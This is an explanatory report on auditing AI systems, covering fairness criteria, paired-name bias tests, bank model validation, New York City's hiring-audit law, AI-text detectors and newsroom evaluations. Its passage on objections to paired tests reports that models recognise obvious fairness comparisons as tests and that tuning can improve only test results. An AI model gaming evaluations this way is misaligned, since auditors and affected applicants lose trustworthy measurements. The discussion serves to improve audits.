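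In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, software that courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The analysis found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

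Both claims can be true at once. For example, a simpler score might label people either high or low risk in two groups of 1,000 with different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group reoffends.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| High risk | 750 | 250 |
| High risk and reoffend | 450 (60% of high risk) | 150 (60% of high risk) |
| Low risk and reoffend | 50 (20% of low risk) | 150 (20% of low risk) |
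| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50/500 = 10% | 150/300 = 50% |

The score is calibrated because people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups. But the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who get the high-risk label, is about four times as high in group A as in the other group. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who get the low-risk label.

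A better algorithm can't remove the conflict unless it makes no mistakes at all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that these criteria cannot all hold when the base rates differ. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. If p is the base rate, then among people with the high-risk label

reoffenders / non-reoffenders = p/(1 − p) × (1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate

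In the table, both groups have a ratio of 1.5, or three reoffenders for every two non-reoffenders. If both error rates were the same in the two groups, the last fraction would be the same too. The ratio would then depend on p alone, and the high-risk label would mean a higher risk in group A than in group B. Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related theorem for scores with many levels.

The theorem doesn't determine which criterion to give up. A judge acting on a score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. A court could equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat some people with the same score differently. The base rates are also open to dispute, because the data record arrests or charges, not all crimes. Similarly,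 a score can be calibrated for the wrong target, as the hospital algorithm's score was for costs.

An auditor therefore has to name the fairness criterion and justify it before seeing the results. The benefits auditors chose a criterion when they defined "fair" as equal error rates for people with regular and irregular pay. Auditors should also report the other measures, so that readers who prefer a different criterion can apply it.

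### Objections to paired tests

A name is a poor stand-in for a person's identity because it also suggests class, age and education, and a model may not connect it with any group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male", using 14.8 million requests to three models for advice on health, salaries and the law. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99% of cases with an explicit statement, but in only 9% to 36% with a name. For race, in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues showed gaps between groups in clearly opposite directions. An audit with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the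 gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

When different cues give different results, the result most of them give isn't necessarily right. Some cues also change more than the apparent identity. Translating a question into a dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, and the model may be reacting to those. Still, the disagreement is a reason to claim less from a test of any one cue. A paired test with names measures the response to names, which matters in itself because hiring software often receives them. If it finds no difference, that does not clear the system of racial bias. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that occur in real life and reporting each one separately.

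Removing names from résumés would not rule out bias either. When Karvonen and Marks left out names and added membership of a college's alumni network to each résumé, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly White ones. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar evidence from nine open models, which could infer identity from the prose of résumés without names.

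Small groups raise a different problem, because an auditor may have too little data to draw conclusions about them. The benefits panel has 80 questions about people with irregular pay. An accuracy of 70% on those questions has a 95% range of about ten points either way, and with only 20 questions the range would be twice as wide. Paired tests largely avoid this problem, since auditors can create as many applications as they need. If 6% of pairs get differing decisions, auditors need about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two points, and about 4,700 for a gap of one point. However, 4,700 pairs made from a dozen résumés would still cover only a dozen kinds of applicant.

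Synthetic applications can't show how often a system is wrong about real people, so auditors may still have too little data to estimate error rates for some groups. They can combine several months of data or choose their queries more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested methods that choose each query based on earlier results. With 250 queries, one of these methods had the lowest average error in estimating the gap between groups on a set of online comments. If there is still too little data, auditors should publish the wide range rather than merge the group into a larger one, because merging would hide the problem.

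The remaining objection is that developers can tune a system to pass a known test, and the swapped name is now very familiar. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request was for, the models described 89% of the obvious side-by-side comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. In disguised comparisons, where the four candidates also differed in quality, the figure was 2%. Both figures come from answers in the models' own words. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, they picked the fairness test for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of comparisons with no demographic difference, so the list itself probably suggested the answer.

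Tuning is harmless if it makes the system treat people alike in general, but it can also improve only the test result, which is harmful. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give the same ratings to both versions of a tweet. This reduced the average gap when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it rated tweets side by side. Karvonen and Marks instead used invented scenarios to alter the models' internal representations of race and gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in realistic hiring tests, including the one with colleges, which had played no part in the adjustment. To find out which kind of tuning a supplier has done, auditors need cues and formats that the supplier has not seen, and they have to replace them regularly.

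## Audits in companies and government agencies

American banks have followed official guidance on checking their models since 2011, and employers in New York City have needed a yearly bias audit for some of their hiring software since July 2023. These regimes are the closest thing to routine AI audits that has run for several years, though neither was designed for chatbots. Government agencies that must check their own AI are running into many of the same difficulties.

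### How a bank validates a model

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition covers a program that predicts which borrowers will default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up their debts.

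The guidance centers on "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. A validator does not meet the regulators' description if nobody repairs the faults they find. AI auditors often lack the standing to get changes made.

Validators first review the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests the developers ran. They then compare the model's outputs with what happened, a step bankers call outcomes analysis. After that, the bank keeps monitoring the model because customers, products and markets change.

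Outcomes analysis is the part closest to measurement science. Suppose a bank has made 10,000 loans, and its model predicted that 2% of the borrowers would default within a year. The bank should see about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone makes that number vary with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If 240 borrowers default, the result is almost three standard deviations too high, and the model looks too optimistic. But borrowers don't default independently, because a recession or a factory closure hits many of them at once. Even a correlation of 0.001 between any two borrowers multiplies the variance by

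1 + 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 11

which raises the standard deviation to about 46. The 40 extra defaults are then unremarkable. A validator who ignored the correlation might send a sound model back for repair, and one who allows for it may need several years of data to catch a bad one.

The comparison is also incomplete, since a bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it turned down would have. Banks are still in a much better position than the benefits agency, because they can see a loan's outcome in their own accounts.

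When results differ too much from predictions, a bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or add a manual correction to its output. How closely the bank checks a model depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. For a minor model, a bank may do little more than keep it on a list and watch whether it becomes important.

The regulators apply the same principles to models that a bank buys, even though the seller may withhold the code and the data. The bank can still compare the model's predictions with outcomes, since that requires only the predictions and the bank's own records.

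A bank's internal audit department checks whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow the policies. It generally doesn't repeat the validators' tests. A clean internal audit is therefore evidence that the checking took place, but much weaker evidence of how accurate any particular model is.

### A schedule that the regulators dropped

The 2011 guidance was more specific than the 2026 version. According to a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 guidance told banks to review every model at least once a year. It also suggested protecting validators' independence by tying their pay to the quality of their reviews, and asked boards or their delegates to approve the bank's policies annually. The 2026 version sets no fixed schedule, mentions independence only briefly,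 and replaces the board's specific duties with a general remark about clear roles.

The revision also has less force. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision, the OCC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the bank becomes unsafe.

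There is a decent argument for dropping the yearly review. Models change when someone updates them or when the economy turns, so a control chart or a change of supplier is a better trigger for review than a fixed date. The current guidance lets banks time reviews according to how often a model changes and how much data they have. But a bank that faces neither a deadline nor the prospect of criticism may put the review off, and without recent tests, its records will show no sign of a problem with the model.

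### Generative AI is outside the guidance

The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, except generative and agentic AI, which the regulators left out as "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their general risk management for those systems. The guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a generative chatbot that explains the score to a customer. The OCC said in its bulletin that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

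By June 2026, bank examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that its examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

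The OCC (2026) followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, it uses "super intelligence" for what US law has so far called artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Examiners are to judge a system by what happens if it fails and how much it can do by itself, not by its sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

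Several components of the framework concern measurement. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists non-determinism among the reasons for adapting how often and how independently a bank checks a system. A bank may set its alarm thresholds according to the variability it expects and watch for rare harmful events as well as average performance. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

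A bank has to send its AI system the same requests many times before launch to find out how much variation to expect in its responses. Like a benefits agency, the bank also needs a far larger test to rule out rare disasters than to measure average performance.

The older method of validation is hard to apply to chatbots. A bank can check a model's default predictions against its records of which borrowers defaulted. It has no such record of whether a chatbot explained an overdraft fee correctly, so it needs reference answers and a grader, and both introduce errors.

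### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier.

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects or, if the software gives scores, the share that scores above the sample median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The legal term for the result is "impact ratio".

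The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell candidates in New York City that it uses such a tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 has complied once it publishes the figure. However, anyone who sues the employer under other laws can use that figure as evidence.

The choice of measurand is partly sound. A paired test with swapped names can't show how a system treats the people who really apply, and selection rates from real applications can. The trouble is with scores. Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply, and 260 from A and 240 from B score above the median. The impact ratio for B is

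(240/500) / (260/500) ≈ 0.92

But the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, 70 from A and 30 from B, so the ratio for interviews is 30/70, or 0.43. The published audit would correctly report 0.92, and readers could not tell from it that B's applicants were less than half as likely to get an interview.

Auditors may use the employer's own hiring data or combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, they may use test data instead. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

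### Inside 116 published audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's start in July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where an audit covers one tool and one type of job. Finding them took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public collection and employers put the reports in different parts of their websites. Some employers or auditors later replaced old reports with new ones at the same address.

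About 75% of the reports used data from real hiring and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. About half of any group will then score above the median, so the ratios come out near 1 whether or not the tool discriminates. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

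In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold for possible discrimination. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. In the remaining 59%, the researchers saw no clear pattern in which groups had the lower rates.

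Chance probably explains part of this. Imagine a fair tool that selects 30% of everybody, and a group of only 50 applicants. The tool should select 15 of them. With 11 or fewer, the group's ratio to the 30% rate falls below 0.8, and this happens by luck about 14% of the time. If four groups are that small, the chance that at least one falls below 0.8 is

1 − 0.86⁴ ≈ 45%

A low ratio in such an audit is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish discrimination, and a ratio of 0.9 in a small group doesn't establish that the tool is free of it.

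Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more such people than applicants with known details. The law requires audits to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out what difference it could make. Gerchick and colleagues did that themselves. Take a group with 100 known applicants, 40 of whom the tool selected, when the best-placed group has a selection rate of 50%. The published ratio is 0.8. If there are also 50 applicants of unknown race and all of them belong to this group, its selection rate lies between

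40/150 ≈ 27% and (40 + 50)/150 = 60%

so the ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Calculated in this way, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which is probably nearer the truth but still large.

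Auditors also interpreted the rule for calculating the ratio differently. Dividing by the highest rate can never give more than 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Two auditors could therefore publish different ratios from identical data, which means the calculation itself was not reproducible.

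Repeating the audits each year has so far revealed little about change. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports, which would mean they repeated the old measurement. Most reports also gave no version number for the tool. If a ratio moves from 0.95 to 0.82, a reader can't tell whether the supplier changed the software, different people applied, or the auditor used different data.

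The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted of tools from the supplier HireVue probably include figures from the same analyses. The law permits pooling, so this may be proper, but a job applicant who looks up one company's audit would reasonably expect it to describe that company.

Suppliers and auditors still drew broad conclusions. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the demographic details of most applicants were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

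### How many employers complied

Nobody knows what share of employers comply, because the number the law covers is unknown. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, where they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

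These figures don't prove widespread disobedience, because the law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters glance at every application can decide that its software falls outside the law, and doesn't have to publish that decision. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer broke the law, judged itself exempt, or uses no such software, an ambiguity that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

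This discretion may also make the published ratios look better than those in hiring generally, since a company with a poor ratio has a reason to conclude that it is exempt. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. This is consistent with the 53% of audits that had at least one low ratio, because a report with 30 ratios, about the average, would more often than not have at least one below 0.8 even if only 4% of all ratios were low.

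The New York State comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the results, published in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

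The two reviews of the 32 companies amount to a small reproducibility test, with reviewers as the instrument. If each of the 17 problems was at a different company and the city's one finding was among them, the reviewers agreed on 16 companies, or 50%. Two people marking at random at the same rates would agree on about 47%, so Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.50 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.06

which is barely better than chance. The comptroller's findings were only "potential" breaches, so the city may have been right about some of them. But a company had no way of knowing from the city's silence whether its audit was adequate.

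Better reviews of published audits would not have found the employers who published nothing, either. The comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI (announcement reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would help most because they don't depend on what the employer chose to post.

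### Agencies that have to check themselves

The White House budget office set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people, such as decisions about access to government services. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards, keep human oversight and offer a way to appeal. If an agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it must test the model another way, such as by sending it queries and examining the answers. If a system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver.

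Here too the organisation decides whether its own system is covered. The benefits chatbot only gives information, and a caseworker makes the decision, so its managers could argue that the chatbot is not a principal basis for any decision. But a claimant who doesn't apply because the chatbot gave the wrong answer never reaches the caseworker. New York's employers can make the same argument when recruiters glance at every application. In both cases the scope of the audit depends on an unmeasured claim about how much weight people give the system's output. The auditors could test that claim by comparing decisions made with and without the output.

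Self-reporting also weakens the list of systems that any auditor has to start from. A 2026 audit by the New York State comptroller examined how New York City governs its agencies' use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the auditors criticised the city for making risk assessments voluntary and for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest yearly report had documented a record number of tools. The count alone can't show whether reporting had improved, agencies were using more AI, or both. A year earlier the comptroller had found that the state government had no effective framework for its agencies either.

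An outside auditor with legal powers can find out more. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, examined nine algorithms used by government bodies and published the results in 2022. It assessed governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and the security of the surrounding computer systems, and considered ethical questions in each area. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance to the risk of bias or unauthorised access. The sample was too small and selective to support an estimate for the whole government, but the auditors found these weaknesses without waiting for a complaint or a voluntary report.

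Most of those criteria concern controls, such as whether someone is responsible, whether documents exist and who can log in. An algorithm can meet all of them and still be wrong one time in five. NIST's evaluation programme of July 2026 measures performance on private datasets and does not examine how an organisation manages its systems. It could eventually give government buyers a performance figure that suppliers have had no chance to tune for, but its first tests are on image analysis and leave out most of the software that agencies use to make decisions about people.

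### The same five questions for each regime

| | Bank validation | OCC framework for generative AI | New York City bias audit | Federal memorandum | NIST programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurand** | Match between predictions and outcomes | Depends on the use | Ratio of groups' selection or scoring rates | Expected performance and risk in real use | Performance on unseen datasets |
| **Frequency** | Usually before first use, then as the bank decides | Before launch and after important changes | Yearly | Before use, then periodically | When a developer submits a model |
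| **Repeatability checks** | None prescribed | Banks may allow for varying output | None | None prescribed | Same questions for every model |
| **Stated uncertainty** | Limits of the model, in words | Expected variability may set thresholds | None, only a count of people left out | None prescribed | Planned with every score |
| **Consequence of failure** | Repair or rebuild the model | Examiner's judgment | None for a low ratio, fines for not auditing or publishing | Stop using the system, or get a waiver | A published score |

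These regimes use several of the methods from earlier sections. Banks compare results with an outside reference and monitor for drift. New York's auditors measure group disparity. The federal memorandum and the OCC framework both call for further checks when the system or its surroundings change. Such checks make sense given the evidence that suppliers alter models without notice.

Repeatability is the most obvious gap. It matters little for an ordinary credit model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a great deal for hiring software built on a language model, which may accept an application and later reject an identical one. The city's audit would record whichever decision the software happened to make. An auditor could resend 200 applications and publish the share whose result changed, for a small fraction of the cost of the rest of the audit.

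The New York and federal rules also don't require anyone to vary the wording of a model's instructions or to compare a grader's scores with human judgments. Employers can change those instructions, so the results of an audit done with one employer's prompt may not hold for another employer using the same tool. Data pooled across employers is therefore less informative for language models than it was for older software.

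The cheapest improvement would be to state the uncertainty. New York's audits usually publish the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, which is all that the calculation needs. Suppose an audit reports that the tool selected 300 of 1,000 people in the largest group and 12 of 50 in a small one. The ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. Statisticians work out its range on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

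√(1/12 − 1/50 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.26

so the 95% range runs from 0.48 to 1.32. A reader who sees "0.80" may think that the tool has just scraped through. The range shows that the audit can't tell a serious disparity from none at all. It also gives the employer a reason to collect more data, which a bare ratio doesn't.

Banks have the most complete measurement method but face the weakest consequences, because regulators have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for neglecting its duties, but not for what the audit finds. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. Under the federal memorandum, an agency must stop using a system that does not comply, but the agency judges its own compliance.

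### The law in December 2026

The New York City law remains in force, and the comptroller's criticism makes stricter enforcement likely. Neither the April guidance nor the November framework is in itself binding on American banks, but banks tend to adopt practices that their examiners ask about.

The European Union has adopted the most demanding rules but postponed the main ones. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

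Once the duties apply, suppliers of these systems will have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, along with the metrics they used to assess it. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods together with metrology bodies. The postponement leaves employers and claimants without these protections for longer. It also gives metrologists about a year more to agree on what a stated accuracy should mean. Without such an agreement, two suppliers could both state "95% accurate" after measuring different things.

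## Audits in universities and newsrooms

Universities and newsrooms use AI systems in their own work and also audit systems that other organisations built. A university that runs students' essays through detection software can see every input and output and can stop using the software at any time, but it has already paid for the software and may not want to find faults in it. A university laboratory that tests a company's chatbot has no such stake in the result, but it works from outside and cannot make the company fix the problems it finds. Newsrooms are in much the same position in both cases.

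### Detectors of AI-written text

Detection software scores how much a text resembles AI writing and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the software flags, matters most to an honest student. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, concludes that no single figure applies universally, because the rate varies widely with the tool, the sample and the settings. The results below come from *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) and from *AI Detector False Positive Rates Compared*, a page on the commercial site GradPilot that labels suppliers' own figures as such.

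| Human-written texts | Detector | Share flagged | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| English test essays by non-native writers | Seven detectors from 2023, on average | 61.3% | Independent |
| The same essays | Pangram, 2025 | 0.00% | Supplier |
| Second-language English, over 300 words | Turnitin | About 1.4% | Supplier |
| Excerpts from six everyday genres | Openly available detectors | Up to 78% | Independent |

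Commercial detectors have probably improved much since 2023, but the lowest false-positive rates come from the companies that sell them. The test essays have also been in circulation since 2023, so a supplier could have tuned its software on them. HEPI cites an independent study that found no false positives in 160 genuine assignments, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

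Detectors still flag essays by learners of English more often, according to a 2026 study of sixteen detectors cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*. This may be because learners tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, as AI models often do. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tests this explanation by comparing academic texts by non-native writers with edited versions of them, so the author and the content stay the same, as in a paired test with swapped names.

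*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* raises another possibility, that detectors react to formal, rigidly structured writing, whoever the writer is. Part of the apparent effect of being a non-native writer would then come from the conditions in which non-native writers usually write. A university could reduce that part by setting less formulaic assignments.

Other groups may face risks that no one has measured properly. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes the evidence about autistic writers as anecdotal. It also points out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, while an AI detector provides no such evidence. An accused student therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

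The settings are part of the instrument. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and each applicant sends five, up to

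1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

of honest applicants would have at least one essay flagged. The true figure is probably lower, because a detector that accepts one essay by a given writer will tend to accept the others.

### Eighteen false accusations out of 108

A false positive rate of 2% doesn't mean that 2% of accusations are false. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. The detector catches 90 of those. It also flags 2% of the 900 honest essays, which makes 18. The university then has 108 flagged essays, and

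18 / 108 ≈ 17%

of the accusations are false. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the accusations would be false. The detector is equally good in both cases, and only the amount of cheating has changed.

The average false-positive rate can also hide differences between groups of students. Suppose second-language writers submit 200 of the 1,000 essays, AI wrote a tenth of the essays in each group, and the detector wrongly flags 6% of honest essays by second-language writers and 1% of honest essays by other students. The detector would wrongly flag 2% of honest essays overall, but about 11 of those 18 essays would be by second-language writers.

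| | Second-language writers | Other students | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written and flagged | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Honest and flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 38% | 9% | 17% |

The overall false positive rate is still 2%, but a fifth of the students now receive 60% of the false accusations.

A university can raise the detector's threshold so that it flags fewer honest essays, but it will then miss more AI-written ones. If the detector caught 70 of the 100 and flagged only 0.5% of honest essays, about 6% of the accusations would be false. But in the 2025 study behind the 78% figure, only one of the four detectors tested could still detect AI text when the researchers capped the false positive rate at 0.5%.

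A tutor's second opinion helps less than it seems to. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites one study in which five people who used language models daily made a single mistake on 300 articles, but another in which people in a Japanese web survey recognised human writing only 31.5% of the time. A tutor who distrusts stiff, repetitive prose may also be reacting to the same features as the detector, so the two opinions would not be independent. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better evidence. A flag can justify asking for them, but these numbers don't support penalising a student because of one.

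### Marks from an AI grader

A department that uses an AI model to mark essays needs to check repeatability first, because small variations between runs can decide whether an essay passes. Suppose repeated marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100, and the pass mark is 50. An essay that would average 48 over many runs passes about one time in four. If the department averages nine runs, the standard deviation of the average is 1 point, and the chance of a pass falls to about 2%.

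Averaging an AI's marks doesn't remove a bias against a style of writing, such as the penalty for informal essays that Jadhav and colleagues found. Tutors should therefore mark a random sample of essays without seeing the AI's marks, and the department should compare the two sets of marks separately for second-language writers and other students.

### University laboratories as auditors

A university laboratory usually audits a system by asking it questions and scoring the answers. For its abortion-law audit, Metaxa's group at Penn needed reference answers that covered different procedures, limits by week of pregnancy, and exceptions. The group also needed national data on pregnancies to estimate how many people were at risk. According to Penn Engineering, the group also audits targeted advertising, online shops' changing prices, search engines, and social media feeds.

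Auditors can do all of this without permission, which protects their independence but limits what they can learn. They can find out that a chatbot is wrong about North Dakota, but usually not why. Metaxa says companies have become less willing to work with researchers and share data, and hopes regulators will make them cooperate.

Outside auditors can still help people who have more leverage than they do. A human rights lawyer negotiating a settlement with a social media platform asked Metaxa for advice. The platform had told the lawyer that it could neither reduce the bias of its content filters nor track any improvement. Metaxa confirmed that the platform could reduce the bias and described tests that the lawyer could ask it to provide over time. A settlement that required these tests would produce repeated measurements that an outside laboratory could hardly get by itself.

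Academic audits tend to happen once. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* examined how three chatbots answered 100 questions about the British general election of July 2024. It used one answer per question from each chatbot, 300 in total, collected in the two weeks before the vote. The design was sensible for that election, but it can't show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question varied or whether the chatbots later improved.

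Incentives explain much of why researchers seldom repeat audits. A research grant ends after a few years, while a chatbot may stay in use for longer and change several times. Journals and conferences prefer new findings, so a doctoral student gains little from repeating last year's audit and getting the same result. Terms of service can forbid automated queries or fake accounts, and a researcher may risk breaking them for one study but not every month. The reference answers also need updating. Repeating the abortion audit means following changes in the law in 50 states, which requires legal expertise and is unlikely to lead to a publication.

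A laboratory could reduce the cost by separating collection from grading. Software can submit the questions every week and store the answers for very little money. People then need to grade only a sample, or go back to the stored answers when something seems to have changed.

### How newsrooms choose their tools

Researchers have widely studied the uses of AI in journalism but have paid little attention to how news providers should evaluate the tools, according to *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), an October briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). The existing research leaves out the business side, including revenue. The briefing therefore begins with other fields, where most evaluators start from a tool's outputs because they can't examine its inner workings.

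In a note to the briefing, CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, explains that newsrooms at first used AI mostly to produce content and judged it by whether it was 100% accurate, but now also use it for more complicated work, such as searching large datasets, where the right test depends on what staff will do with the results. She lists questions that researchers should take up, including how well human review catches mistakes and how to adjust an evaluation when the model changes. If a tool makes errors in 10% of its summaries and editors catch 80% of them, 2% of the published summaries still contain errors. Very few newsrooms would know their tool's error rate or the share of errors their editors catch.

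CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) found that newsrooms' written policies tend to state principles and values without much practical advice. Many journalists try several tools and keep the one they like. In Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism*, Florent Daudens of the AI company Hugging Face objects that such a trial measures a preference for a style of answer and can't show which tool summarises an article more accurately. The article describes a more rigorous test of two kinds of tool, developed with academics and journalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* argues that the benchmarks AI companies use rarely measure what matters in a newsroom.

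### A failed test and a launch

In December 2025 the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn the newspaper's articles into audio for each listener. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports the results of the Post's internal tests. Testers marked each script as publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of testing. Staff described invented and misattributed quotes, and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk.

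The product team recommended the launch anyway, with a label warning that the podcast was unfinished and could contain errors. A note in the app advises listeners to "verify information" against the source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). After staff protested, the company stood by the podcast. A spokesperson said it was a beta version and that products launch fully only if they prove successful for the customer.

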